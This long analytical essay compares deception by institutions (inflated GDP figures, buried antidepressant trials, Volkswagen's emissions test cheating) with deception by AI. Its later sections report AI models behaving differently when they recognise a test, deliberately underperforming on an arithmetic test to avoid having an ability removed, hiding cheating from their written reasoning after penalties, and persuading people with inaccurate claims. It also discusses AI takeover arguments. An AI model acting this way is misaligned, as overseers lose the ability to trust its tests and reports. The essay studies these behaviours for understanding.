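Economic growth usually makes a country brighter at night, and governments cannot edit what satellites record. Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator’s GDP Growth Estimates?*, used this to check official figures for gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces. He asked whether the same increase in light went with more reported growth in autocracies than in democracies. In simplified form, the method estimates

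reported growth = (*a* + *b* × autocracy) × growth in light

where autocracy runs from 0 for the freest countries to 1 for the least free. Suppose *a* is 0.3 and *b* is 0.1. If both countries become 10% brighter, the democracy reports 3% growth and the autocracy 4%. If light is an equally good guide to real activity in both, the autocracy has overstated its growth by a third.

Martinez estimated that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35%, so an autocracy whose economy grew by 4% would report about 5.4%. After 20 years at these rates, the reported economy would be about 31% larger than the real one.

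This result depends on the assumption about light. Autocracies might differ from democracies in some way that changes how much light they produce, such as having more heavy industry or fewer rural streetlights. In an earlier draft, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator’s GDP Estimates?* (2017), Martinez reports that economic structure, urbanisation, electrification and the quality of statistical offices did not explain the gap.

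His better evidence is that the gap was larger in years of low growth, before elections, and after a country became ineligible for foreign aid. A fixed difference in streetlights would not produce these changes. A government has little reason to exaggerate while it needs to look poor to qualify for aid, but it gains one when it loses the aid. The misreporting comes close to meeting the functional definition of deception, because it changes with how much the government would gain from a false belief.

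The satellite data also have problems. John Gibson and colleagues warned economists in 2021 that the older satellites, whose data run from 1992 to 2013, produced blurred images, could not register differences in very bright cities and measured activity in the countryside poorly. These errors might favour autocracies if autocracies tend to be more rural.

Studies of China, the largest autocracy, disagree. Hunter Clark, Maxim Pinkovskiy and Xavier Sala-i-Martin used night lights in 2017 to assess China's official figures, and concluded that these might understate its growth. Wei Chen and colleagues used tax records instead and found in 2019 that China had overstated its growth by nearly two percentage points a year since 2008. Martinez's figure is an average, so it can be correct overall but wrong for a particular country. A bank about to lend to one government cannot use it to judge how far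 to trust that government's accounts.

The study by Chen and his colleagues also shows that growth figures can be exaggerated without a ruler ordering it. Local officials in China are promoted partly for local growth, so they overstate it. The national statistics office knows this and revises their figures down, but Chen and his colleagues think it has not revised them enough since 2008. The government in Beijing may therefore be among those misled.

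In other cases the pressure comes from the top. *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, a summary from the Becker Friedman Institute at Martinez's university, reports that the Soviet Union executed the civil servants in charge of its 1937 census because the findings were unsatisfactory. The officials who ran the next census, in 1939, would not have needed to be told what was expected, and they reported a considerably larger population.

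The summary suggests that checks and balances restrain democratic governments, which have the same incentive. These checks do not always work. Money and Banking's *Illuminating GDP* cites Greece's public debt figures and Argentina's inflation figures as examples of manipulation in relatively democratic countries.

Many figures are wrong without anyone having manipulated them. *How much should we trust developing country GDP?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes unreliable figures, particularly in Africa, to limited data and overstretched statistical offices. When Ghana updated its methods in 2010, its official GDP rose by about 60%. Its statisticians had understated the economy for years, against the interests of a government that wanted to look successful.

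### Antidepressant trials as filed and as published

A medical field has many members with goals, but nobody directs it. It can still give doctors a false picture, and for antidepressants we know quite precisely how large the distortion is.

Before an American drug company can sell a new medicine, it must register its trials with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and state in advance which result will count as the main one. It must then submit all the results, including the raw data. It has no such duty to medical journals, where most doctors learn about drugs. The FDA's files are therefore a complete list to check the journals against.

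In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) compared the FDA's judgements of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients, with what journals published. The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of those were published. It had judged the other 36 negative or questionable. Only three of these were published as such, while 11 were published as if they were positive and 22 were never published. A doctor who read every published trial would have found that 48 of 51, or 94%, favoured the drug, whereas the FDA had judged only 51% of all the trials positive.

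All 11 misleading articles highlighted a favourable result other than the main one specified in advance. Two mentioned the disappointing main result further down, and nine left it out.

The drugs worked better than a placebo, as Turner and his colleagues point out, but the journals exaggerated the benefit. The average benefit was 0.41 standard deviations in the published trials and 0.31 in the FDA's files. If patients' scores follow a bell curve, the average patient on the drug did better than 62% of patients on the placebo, not the 66% implied by the published trials. For some patients, that difference might decide whether the side effects are worth it.

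Fourteen years later, *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated the analysis for four drugs that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013.

| | 12 older drugs | 4 newer drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Trials in the FDA's files | 74 | 30 |
| Positive, according to the FDA | 38 | 15 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 15 |
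| – published as such | 3 | 7 |
| – published as positive | 11 | 2 |
| – not published | 22 | 6 |
| Average benefit in the FDA's files | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Average benefit in journals | 0.41 | 0.29 |

Journals were reporting failed trials more honestly than before, but still not fully. Of the 24 newer trials that were published, 17 (71%) looked positive, while the true figure was 50%. Nearly all the unpublished trials were of one drug, vilazodone, and the two most recent drugs had none. The exaggeration of the drugs' benefit fell from 0.10 to 0.05, but the benefit itself was also smaller, so journals still overstated it by about a fifth, down from a third. When the researchers counted only doses that the FDA had clearly approved, the exaggeration disappeared.

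The rules for reporting trials changed between the two groups of drugs. From 2005, leading journals refused to publish trials that had not been registered in advance, and a 2007 law made companies post their results in a public database. Turner and his colleagues think these rules played a major part, but they admit that lawsuits and bad publicity might have been enough. The law can hardly have worked through its penalties, because authorities had left more than $5 billion in fines uncollected.

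### Who hid the failures?

The drug companies gained most. *Effectiveness of antidepressants* (Ioannidis, 2008) puts their yearly sales in the billions of dollars. Somebody must have chosen to present 11 unsuccessful trials as successes, but Turner and his colleagues could not tell whether the companies had never submitted the unpublished trials or journals had rejected them.

Published research can mislead readers even when nobody intends it to. *Prying Open the File Drawer* (Sparks, 2009) explains the worst case, which the psychologist Robert Rosenthal described in 1979. Suppose 100 teams test a drug that does nothing. By the usual statistical standard, about five will find an apparently real effect by chance. If those five publish and the other 95 leave their results in a drawer, a reader will find five successes and no failures, even though each published report is accurate. The other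 teams may have thought that a null result was dull, or that their experiment had gone wrong.

This happens even where no company stands to gain. Annie Franco and colleagues reported in 2014 that, among 221 social science experiments they followed, those with strong results were 40 percentage points more likely to be published than those with null results. Most researchers with null results had never written them up, often because they expected rejection, so journals were not mainly to blame. Editors who prefer striking findings can therefore shape a field by discouraging researchers from submitting null results.

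A company that hides a failed trial to protect its sales deceives doctors. A researcher who abandons a null result because she would rather work on something else also misleads them, but without intending to. A doctor who reads the journals cannot tell why a result is missing, and she prescribes the same treatment in either case.

The FDA had the truth in its files the whole time, and anyone could request the files on the older drugs under freedom of information law. The agency was well informed, but the doctors it was meant to protect were not. This difficulty recurs when we say that an institution "misleads decision makers", because some of those decision makers may know the truth.

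### Institutions with better records

Other institutions report honestly even when they could easily distort the truth. In 1977 Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler checked the rain forecasts of the US National Weather Service. When its forecasters gave a 30% chance of rain, it rained on about 30% of those days. The service's hurricane centre publishes its own errors every year, and its three-day forecasts of a storm's path have become more than twice as accurate since 1990. Weather forecasters have advantages that railway planners lack. They learn the outcome within days, make thousands of similar forecasts, and have nobody paying them to make optimistic ones.

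Budget forecasts are a harder test, because governments like good news. In 2011 the economist Jeffrey Frankel examined official forecasts from 33 countries. On average they overestimated the budget balance by 0.2% of GDP one year ahead and 1.5% three years ahead. He did not select governments known to have lied, so this is fairly good evidence that mild optimism is normal. But Chile, which leaves the key assumptions to panels of independent experts, had avoided the bias. The Congressional Budget Office, which makes forecasts for both parties in the US Congress, has been about as accurate as private forecasters.

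Norway has done something similar for public works. Since 2000, outside consultants have had to review the cost of any large state project before parliament votes on it. Parliament sets a budget that the consultants expect to be enough 85% of the time, and roughly 80% of the early projects stayed within it. However, cost estimates often rose a good deal before the vote, when a project was still one idea among several. The reform gave parliament a reliable estimate for the project it voted on, but the earlier estimates may not have shown which idea was cheapest.

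Forecasts that were once reliable can also become biased. Konstantin Kashin, Gary King and Samir Soneji showed in 2015 that the US Social Security Administration's forecasts were roughly unbiased until about 2000, but after that increasingly made the pension system look healthier than it turned out to be. The researchers suggested that the agency's actuaries had become so determined to resist political pressure that they also resisted new evidence, such as data showing that people were living longer than expected.

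Science can correct itself, and in the case of antidepressants it partly did. Researchers discovered the bias, a leading journal published their finding, and later reviewers looked for the missing trials. *Comparative efficacy and acceptability of 21 antidepressant drugs for the acute treatment*, published in 2018, combined 522 published and unpublished trials covering 116,477 patients. It found that all 21 drugs beat a placebo, mostly by a modest amount. But Prozac, the first of Turner's 12 drugs, went on sale in the late 1980s, so doctors had prescribed such drugs for about 20 years before they could read how far the journals had exaggerated the drugs' benefits.

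A more basic reform removes the reason for hiding failures. In a *registered report*, a journal reviews the plan for a study and agrees to publish it before anyone knows the result. More than 300 journals had adopted or offered this format by 2021, though few of the major medical ones had. In 2021, Anne Scheel and colleagues compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary articles. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary articles but only 44% of the registered reports. Some of that gap may exist because researchers choose the format for riskier ideas, but it is similar to the gap between the journals and the FDA.

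Professional norms also restrain people, sometimes even when following them brings severe punishment. Andreas Georgiou took over Greece's statistics office in 2010 and reported a larger deficit than the government had admitted. The European Union's statisticians accepted his figures, but Greek prosecutors pursued him through the courts for years. In August 2025, President Trump dismissed the head of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics hours after it published weak employment figures. Neither case is evidence that the figures were wrong. If governments can punish accurate statisticians, a country's good statistical record may depend as much on rules that protect them as on their honesty.

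In Gujarat, Duflo and her colleagues found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge a little more, but this was not enough to keep audits honest. The experiment does not show that the auditors lacked professional standards, since the same firms reported far more truthfully once the rules let them do so without losing clients.

### How common is it?

Researchers usually look for deception where they expect to find it. In Gujarat, the regulator, the auditors and the factories all told Duflo and her colleagues before the experiment that the audits were unreliable. Turner had seen the FDA's files as an insider. Nobody has run a similar experiment on the inspectors who certify lifts, for example, and if someone did and found nothing wrong, few people would hear about it. Studies of institutional deception can therefore suffer from the publication bias that some of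 them describe.

Hidden cases bias the record in the other direction, because successful deceptions leave no scandal to study. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales estimated how many company frauds stay hidden by studying the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen in 2002, after its client Enron turned out to be a fraud. Andersen's other clients had to find new auditors, who had strong reason to look closely. Suppose investigators exposed fraud at 3% of these companies, but at only 1% of similar companies that had kept their auditors. If Andersen's clients had been no more dishonest than the rest, at least two-thirds of the frauds at the other companies must have gone unnoticed. With the real data, the researchers estimated that only about a third of frauds normally come to light, and that around 10% of large American listed companies commit securities fraud in any year.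 If the new auditors missed some frauds, both the hidden share and the true rate are higher.

Their estimate also implies that around 90% of large companies are not committing this kind of fraud. Someone who knew only the famous scandals might guess a lower figure, while someone who trusted the official count of frauds would expect a higher one.

The studies of audits and antidepressants are stronger evidence than collections of scandals, because they started from complete lists of plants and trials. Duflo and her colleagues included every eligible plant in two regions, although about 30% of the plants filed no audit in a given year, and the dirtiest may have been the least likely to file. Turner and his colleagues included every relevant trial of 12 drugs. Flyvbjerg and his co-authors could use only projects with good enough records. They thought well-managed projects were more likely to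 have them, in which case their figures understate the problem.

Misleading reports were therefore common in some specific settings. Auditors falsely passed 29% of readings, almost nine in ten transport projects cost more than forecast, and 33 of 36 unsuccessful antidepressant trials were either left unpublished or published as successes. In each case, the people who produced the information, or those who paid them, stood to gain from a favourable answer, and the people who relied on it could not easily check it. Reports were much more reliable where those conditions were absent, as in weather forecasting, or where a government removed them, as in Norway.

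No one can turn these figures into a rate for institutions in general, because that would require a list of all the reports that firms, ministries and professions give to decision makers, and a way to check a random sample of them. The figures also count misleading reports whether or not anyone meant to deceive. An invented pollution reading is plainly deliberate, but an overrun on a railway or a missing drug trial may result from dishonesty, optimism or a failure to write up a dull result.

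## Whether deception by groups differs from deception by AI

Somebody at Volkswagen clearly meant to deceive, which is less certain when a drug trial goes missing or a railway runs over budget. Software in the company's diesel cars recognised an official emissions test and reduced the engine's pollution until the test was over. Some AI models do something that looks similar when they recognise that a task is probably a safety test and behave differently in it. In both cases, the results don't show how the system behaves outside tests, which is what the testers wanted to know.

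### Volkswagen's two modes

In 2017 Volkswagen pleaded guilty to three crimes and accepted the detailed statement of facts in its *Rule 11 Plea Agreement* with the Justice Department. In 2006 the company was designing a diesel engine for the United States, where strict new limits on nitrogen oxides, which are harmful exhaust gases, were about to apply. The managers responsible realised that they could not build a diesel that met the limits and attracted enough American buyers.

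Engineers working under managers at Volkswagen adapted software from Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary. American regulators test cars on rollers, following a published schedule of speeds. When the software recognised the schedule, it ran the emissions controls at full strength. On the road it weakened them, and the cars sometimes emitted 35 times as much pollution as the standards allowed.

The statement identifies six senior managers who knew, all below the company's management board. Many engineers knew too, and some objected. In May 2006 one warned colleagues by email that the Audi function existed only to beat the test and could not be used in America as it stood. That November, engineers took their objections to the head of engine development, who told them to carry on and not to get caught. His successor gave the same permission after an angry meeting in October 2007.

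In 2012 some of the Volkswagen cars began to break down. Engineers suspected that these cars were staying in test mode on ordinary roads, which put too much strain on the exhaust system. They showed two senior managers a document explaining this, and the managers told them to destroy it. The engineers then improved the software so that a car started in road mode and switched to test mode only when it recognised a test. The new version recognised tests partly by checking the steering wheel, which nobody turns when a car is tested on rollers. Volkswagen installed it in cars it had already sold and told their owners that the update was an improvement.

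Outsiders discovered Volkswagen's cheating. Researchers at West Virginia University tested three diesel cars on the road for the International Council on Clean Transportation and found that two, both Volkswagens, emitted up to about 40 times the legal limit. Volkswagen's managers learned of the results in March 2014. For almost a year and a half, they gave regulators false explanations and offered repairs that hid the cause. California's regulator ran more tests and asked more specific questions, and it and its federal counterpart threatened not to approve the 2016 models. On 18 August 2015, managers approved a script to keep the cheating secret at a meeting the next day. An employee ignored the script and told the regulator that the cars treated their exhaust differently on test rollers and on the road.

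Volkswagen's deception lasted more than nine years and covered about 590,000 cars in the United States, according to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. How senior the people who knew about it were is still in dispute. American and German prosecutors later charged the former chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, who denies wrongdoing.

This was deception by any of the definitions discussed earlier, since the software was useless unless regulators believed the test results. It also looks like the work of a group agent. Four people in turn ran the department that developed the engines, and each kept the scheme going. When the cars broke down, the company fixed the deceptive software as well as the exhaust systems.

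### Models that recognise a test

When a model recognises that it is being tested, AI researchers call this *evaluation awareness*. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, published an experiment on it with OpenAI in September 2025. The researchers trained two models, o3 and o4-mini, to consult written rules before acting. The rules prohibited covert behaviour, such as secretly breaking a restriction or hiding relevant information from the user. Across 26 kinds of test, o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%.

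But the models' written reasoning, which they produce before answering, often mentioned that the situation might be a test. The researchers edited this reasoning and let the models continue from it. The models took covert actions less often when the edited reasoning mentioned a test, and more often when it did not. The researchers therefore could not rule out that some of the improvement came from models recognising the tests.

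System cards, the reports that AI companies publish on the abilities and risks of new models, still described this problem in 2026. They commonly report that a model sometimes remarks that it is probably in a test, and warn that it may also recognise tests without saying so. Some describe attempts to suppress this recognition inside the model to see whether its behaviour gets worse.

Volkswagen's engineers wrote the test detector in its cars on purpose, whereas AI companies would much prefer their models to behave the same way everywhere. A model can learn to spot tests because its training data included a great deal about AI testing, or because its training rewarded good behaviour in situations that resembled tests.

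A model may behave better in tests without deceiving anyone. It may have learned a habit of caution that only artificial situations trigger, as some pupils write neatly only in exams. It may also treat an implausible scenario as fiction, in which case its behaviour there is a poor guide to its behaviour in a real situation, which could be better or worse. Under the functional definition, it deceives its testers only if it behaves well because of what they will believe as a result.

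Researchers can check whether a model is deceiving its testers by changing the consequences of the test result. In December 2024, Apollo gave several models an arithmetic test. In one version, the models could read documentation stating that any model scoring above 50% would have its arithmetic ability removed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, made by Anthropic, scored 99% without this warning and 34% with it. The sums were equally hard in both versions, so neither habit nor a sense that the test is unreal explains the difference very well. This behaviour resembles what Volkswagen did much more than a general tendency to behave well in tests does. However, Apollo gave the model a motive for cheating, so the result does not show how often models find such motives themselves.

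### Where the intention lies, and who could prove it

At Volkswagen, the intention to deceive was divided among managers who authorised the software, engineers who built it under protest, and others who repeated false explanations to regulators. A court could trace the plan through emails, presentations and witnesses, hundreds of whom the company's investigators interviewed.

When an AI system deceives people, the first question is who intended it. If a manufacturer instructs a chatbot to hide a fault in its heaters, the chatbot is in the position of a press officer given a false brief, and the manufacturer is deceiving its customers by new means. AI deception differs most from deception by groups when a model misleads people against the wishes of its developer and its user. There may then be no human planner to question, so investigators have to rely on the model's reasoning and its internal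 states, which are the numbers the network computes while producing an answer.

A model's written reasoning, like a company's internal email, can be candid, but either may become less so when the writer expects someone to read it. In August 2015 a Volkswagen lawyer told engineers that an order to preserve documents was coming and that they should check what they had. Several took this as advice to delete documents, and according to the Justice Department, about 40 employees at Volkswagen and Audi deleted thousands between them. OpenAI researchers reported a comparable effect in training in March 2025. When they penalised a model for writing about cheating in its reasoning, it learned to stop mentioning the cheating but often kept cheating.

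A model's internal states are harder to disguise than written records, and companies have no real equivalent. Researchers can look for an internal pattern that appears when a model is being tested, weaken it and observe what changes. But they have to infer what the pattern represents, whereas a company's instruction to its staff not to get caught needs little interpretation.

The bigger advantage is that a researcher can give the same model the same task a thousand times with one sentence altered, as Apollo did with its arithmetic test. Nobody can rerun the meeting of November 2006 to find out what the head of engine development would have decided if American regulators had tested cars on the road. The functional definition depends on what would have happened under different conditions, so in principle it is easier to apply to a model than to a company, although the model may notice the experiment.

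### AI against expert persuaders

Volkswagen had to fool a few regulators, whose job included reading its technical claims. Anyone who wants to mislead voters or customers has to hold their attention and change their minds, and researchers have directly compared AI with people at these tasks.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes four experiments with 6,923 people in almost 19,000 conversations. In the experiments on attitudes, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and then rated the proposal again. They were not told whether the persuader was a person or an AI model. A control group chatted with an AI model about something non-political.

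The human persuaders had an incentive to try hard, since the best could win up to £1,000. The debaters also chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. All 56 debaters had reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The effects below are differences from the control group, in points on the 100-point scale.

| Human persuaders | Their average effect | AI's lead over them |
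|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters a coaching tool that showed them how well each conversation had gone and what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards, these debaters used more facts but did not clearly become more persuasive, and the AI still led them by 4.1 points.

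Slowing down the AI made more difference. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers held it to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable factual claims in an average conversation also fell, from about 37 to about 12. Across all types of human and AI persuaders, those who made more claims persuaded more. The AI therefore seems to have won by saying more rather than by special insight into people.

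This is worrying because Hackenburg and colleagues found that inaccurate claims were associated with persuasion about as strongly as accurate ones. Participants could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, and how much they suspected a partner of making things up was almost unrelated to how much the partner had got wrong. Some models were more accurate than the human persuaders, and others were much less accurate.

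*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) had already reported a larger set of experiments, in which 76,977 people took part in tests of 19 models on 707 political issues. The researchers checked 466,769 of the models' claims. Extra training for persuasion raised a model's persuasive effect by as much as 51%, and better instructions raised it by as much as 27%. Where these methods made a model more persuasive, they also made it less accurate.

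The researchers told the models to persuade, so these results show what models can do, not what they are inclined to do. The false claims are also not necessarily deception, since a model that states 37 facts in a quarter of an hour may get several wrong by mistake. But a developer who rewards only persuasion should expect accuracy to suffer, just as curiosity did when the school paid only for test results.

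When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had gone from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero.

The AI was also better at persuading people to give real money. In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for seven years increased donations by 6.6 pence on average, and the AI increased them by 21.3 pence. When participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

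### Tailoring and cost

Organisations have long told different audiences different things. Volkswagen, for example, gave regulators technical descriptions and sold customers "clean diesel". In the 2025 experiments, personalisation mattered less than training and instructions, although people often fear that AI will go further than organisations and fit every message to its reader's personality. A chatbot can also adapt without a personal profile by answering any objection the reader has just raised, as a good canvasser does.

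Price may be a more important difference. The canvassers in the 2026 experiments earned £140 an hour, which is unusually high. Suppose instead that a campaign pays £16 an hour and each canvasser holds four conversations an hour. Each conversation then costs £4 and moves the listener 6.9 points, or 58 pence a point. If an AI conversation costs 10 pence and moves the listener 12.9 points, the AI costs under a penny a point, which is about 75 times cheaper.

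This leaves out the cost of getting people to listen. The researchers paid participants about £12 an hour, or £3 for 15 minutes. If a campaign had to pay that too, a point would cost about £1 with a canvasser and 24 pence with AI, making AI only about four times cheaper. Very cheap persuasion is therefore most useful to someone who already has people's attention.

### One persuader or a whole campaign?

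The experiments set AI against one person at a time, under rules that removed some of the help an organisation gives its staff. Human persuaders could not copy and paste, which prevented them from using prepared answers as well as AI, and they could not begin typing until their partner had replied. A campaign could give its canvassers hundreds of tested paragraphs, which might reduce the AI's advantage, since that advantage came largely from speed and volume. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that the interface may have slowed people down. They add that the persuaders were strangers to their audience, and that friends or doctors might do better.

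Unlike a canvasser, a campaign organisation can buy advertising, recruit trusted speakers, repeat its message for years and, like the tobacco companies, influence which research gets done. Its total effect depends on how many people it reaches as well as how far it moves each one. An advertisement that moves a million viewers by a tenth of a point has the same total effect as about 7,750 of the AI conversations.

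Comparing AI with an individual human caller is fair when a fraudster uses a chatbot to replace a room full of callers, but not for a chatbot that millions of people consult every week. Such a chatbot can reach as many people as a broadcaster while holding a conversation with each of them. Its users come to it for their own reasons, so no one has to pay for their attention. If its developer or the model itself favoured one side, the nearest human equivalent would be a very large campaign whose canvassers all followed the same line. No experiment has compared AI with such a campaign, and results from single conversations do not show which would be more persuasive.

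A company can also use AI in a campaign to mislead the public. It then needs fewer employees, which leaves fewer people who might object or talk to a journalist.

### Five hundred people or five hundred copies

Imagine an organisation in which 500 people know a damaging secret. Each has a 0.1% chance of revealing it in any year, whatever the others do. The chance that at least one of them reveals it within five years is

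1 − 0.999^(500 × 5) ≈ 92%

Now replace the people with 500 copies of one AI model, which all reach the same decision each year. Together they have only as many chances to leak as one person:

1 − 0.999⁵ ≈ 0.5%

On average, about 2.5 members of each group will talk within five years. The leaks among the people are spread out, so at least one person will probably talk. The AI copies have a 99.5% chance of all staying silent and a 0.5% chance of all 500 talking.

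Real groups fall between these extremes, because the chance of exposure depends on the number of independent decisions rather than the number of members. If the 500 copies worked in 20 roles, and each role made one independent decision, the chance of exposure would be about 10%. It would be the same for 500 employees in 20 departments if everyone followed their department head. Volkswagen's engineers did not decide independently either. They shared managers, careers and a fear of the consequences, and those who objected did so to their superiors.

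### Grimes's model of secrets

The physicist David Robert Grimes published a calculation of this kind to show that certain conspiracy theories are implausible. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, gives the chance that a secret known to *N* people comes out within *t* years as

*L* = 1 − e^(−*t* × (1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*))

where *p* is each person's yearly chance of leaking it. To estimate *p*, he took three secrets that insiders had exposed and assumed that each had had at least an even chance of coming out by then.

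| Secret | People assumed to know | Years until exposure | Yearly chance of a leak per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet surveillance by the US National Security Agency (NSA) | 30,000 | 6 | 0.0004% |
| The Tuskegee study, which left black men with syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 0.0004% |
| Unsound forensic science at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 0.0245% |

Even at the lowest of these rates, a faked moon landing known to all 411,000 people working for NASA in 1965 would have had a 95% chance of being exposed within 3.7 years. A conspiracy could have no more than about 1,250 members if it were to keep the risk of exposure below 5% for ten years.

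Critics soon found a mathematical mistake in how Grimes modelled groups that shrink as their members die. His graphs showed that the chance of a secret having already come out fell over time in these groups. A reader of the journal, nmrqip (2016), in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, compared this to dead patients coming back to life. Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, replaced the faulty equation. The mistake did not affect his results for groups of constant size, on which his main conclusions rested.

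Grimes's formula also treats 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, the chance of at least one leak in a year, as the average number of leaks a year. His later restatement, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (2021), does the same. For our 500 people, the formula gives 86% instead of 92%. The gap is wider for very large groups, because the formula never allows more than one expected leak a year. By his own assumptions, Grimes therefore understates how likely big conspiracies are to leak.

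The data are a more serious weakness. In *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up* (Robbins, 2017), the journalist Martin Robbins objects that the numbers of people involved are guesses. The 30,000 figure is the NSA's entire staff, though perhaps only hundreds or even tens knew about the programme. If 300 knew, the estimated rate per person would be 100 times higher. Grimes chose large numbers to be generous to the conspirators.

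Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, points to an error in the other direction. All three secrets in the sample came out, and nobody can include secrets that were never exposed, so the sample makes secrets look harder to keep than they are. He also reports the philosopher M Dentith's objection that the people who exposed these cases had discovered the wrongdoing and were not conspirators themselves. Hagen replies that they were at least insiders, but he agrees that the size of the whole institution is a poor guide to how many people were in a position to find out.

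The figure of 0.1% is an assumption, and the estimated chance of exposure depends heavily on it. For 500 people over five years, that chance ranges from 1% at Grimes's lowest rate to 46% at his highest. The comparison with AI depends less on the rate, because at each rate 500 independent people are far more likely to leak than one.

If 50 people at Volkswagen knew the secret for nine years, and each had a 0.1% chance per year of revealing it, there was a 64% chance that none would, so the company's silence would not be surprising. The employee who finally spoke did so after outsiders had measured the pollution and regulators had threatened to block sales. By then Volkswagen had been selling the cars for years and, as Hagen notes, a conspiracy only has to stay secret long enough to achieve its purpose.

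### Copies that confess

The calculation for the copies assumes that a model is as unlikely to reveal a secret as an employee is. But if training has made the model willing to admit what it is doing when asked, every copy will admit it, and asking one is enough to expose the deception. A developer can at least try to give every copy the same honest character, which a company cannot do with its staff. Because the copies decide alike, the outcome depends heavily on whether that attempt succeeds.

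However, copies of a model do not always make the same choice. The model o3, for example, cheated in some of METR's tests and not in others. This makes a secret harder to keep. If a model would reveal a hidden aim in only one conversation in 10,000, investigators who held 50,000 separate conversations with it would have a 99% chance of hearing about it. They could not question a human engineer 50,000 times and have the engineer forget each interview before the next.

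They would then have to decide whether to believe the confession. Language models invent things, and one that has read many stories about treacherous machines may occasionally produce a false confession. Human confessions raise the same difficulty. Hagen cites people who claimed a part in President Kennedy's assassination, but whose claims did not settle the matter. A confession is most useful when it leads to something investigators can check, as the one at Volkswagen did.

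Dissent inside a company leaves evidence that others can check. The engineers who objected in 2006 did not stop the deception, but their objections later became evidence of it. A single model has no colleagues to argue with, although its reasoning may show that it considered being honest and decided against it.

AI systems can also leave far more complete logs than people do. A developer can store every message and action, and the model cannot delete them unless someone has given it access. Even Volkswagen later recovered many of the files its staff had deleted. But somebody has to read the logs to discover a deception, and a busy system produces more than any team can read. The developer may also have reasons to keep quiet about what it finds. A group of people would then be keeping the secret, so the calculation for human groups would apply again.

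The researchers in West Virginia could detect Volkswagen's excess emissions without a confession or an internal email because they measured the cars on ordinary roads, where the software had no test to recognise. The closest equivalent for an AI model is to examine logs of its real work. These are better evidence of its ordinary behaviour than scenarios built by testers, because real work gives the model fewer signs that it is being tested.

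## Whether arguments for AI catastrophe prove too much about corporations

In 2015 Volkswagen employed about 600,000 people, made machines that no individual could have designed, and had spent nine years deceiving regulators to sell them. Nobody feared it would take over the world. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, asks why people who fear superhuman AI do not draw the same conclusion about corporations. ("X-risk" means existential risk, the risk of human extinction or something comparably bad and permanent.) If the usual reasoning about AI applies equally well to companies, and companies have not ended the world, then the reasoning is mistaken or incomplete.

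### One argument, two subjects

Grace sets out the standard case for AI catastrophe as she understands it, and then repeats it with corporations in place of AI systems.

| Step | Superhuman AI | Corporations |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | AI systems will probably be goal-directed, because such systems are useful | Corporations are goal-directed, because that pays |
| Conflict | Their goals will probably be about as bad for people as an empty universe | A corporation's goals, such as revenue, are not humanity's goals either |
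| Power | They will be able to take control of the future, suddenly or by gradually gathering resources | Corporations outperform individuals, and they gather money and influence |
| Conclusion | The future will very likely be bad | The future will very likely be bad |

By "superhuman" Grace means somewhat more capable than the most capable human. A large company clears that bar on many tasks.

A few of the supporting reasons concern machine learning and do not apply to companies, though Grace thinks the argument does not need them. That seems fair, since companies acquire unintended goals in other ways, for example when their principals reward a proxy for what they want or when competition drives out the scrupulous.

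The step about conflict fits companies less well. It rests on the claims that almost any goal gives a system a reason to seek control of everything useful, and that human values are "fragile", so a system whose values differ slightly from ours would create an almost worthless future. If these claims hold for goals in general, they should hold for a company's goals. But Grace points out that companies' goals overlap with ours enough that many people are glad companies exist. Companies seek power and cause problems, but so far people and other organisations have kept those problems more or less under control.

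She expects three replies: corporations are made up of humans, who can rein them in; they are not smart enough; and they are not coherent enough. She responds that anyone who relies on one of these differences must include it in the argument about AI. Someone who has argued only that AI will be goal-directed, misaligned and smarter than a person cannot exempt corporations for being incoherent, because that argument does not require coherence.

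The question is older than Grace's essay. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* (2016) asked whether any human organisation has the features that people expect to make AI catastrophic and, if none does, what distinguishes organisations from such an AI. *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity* treated the intelligence of organisations as a reason not to worry, and reports that Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI risk, did not count organisations as the relevant kind of intelligence because they are less versatile than people. The objection appears again in AI Impacts' later list, *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of the list replied that no explanation was necessary. There are obvious differences between a company and a superhuman machine, but they do not all matter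 equally, and some were only predictions when Grace wrote.

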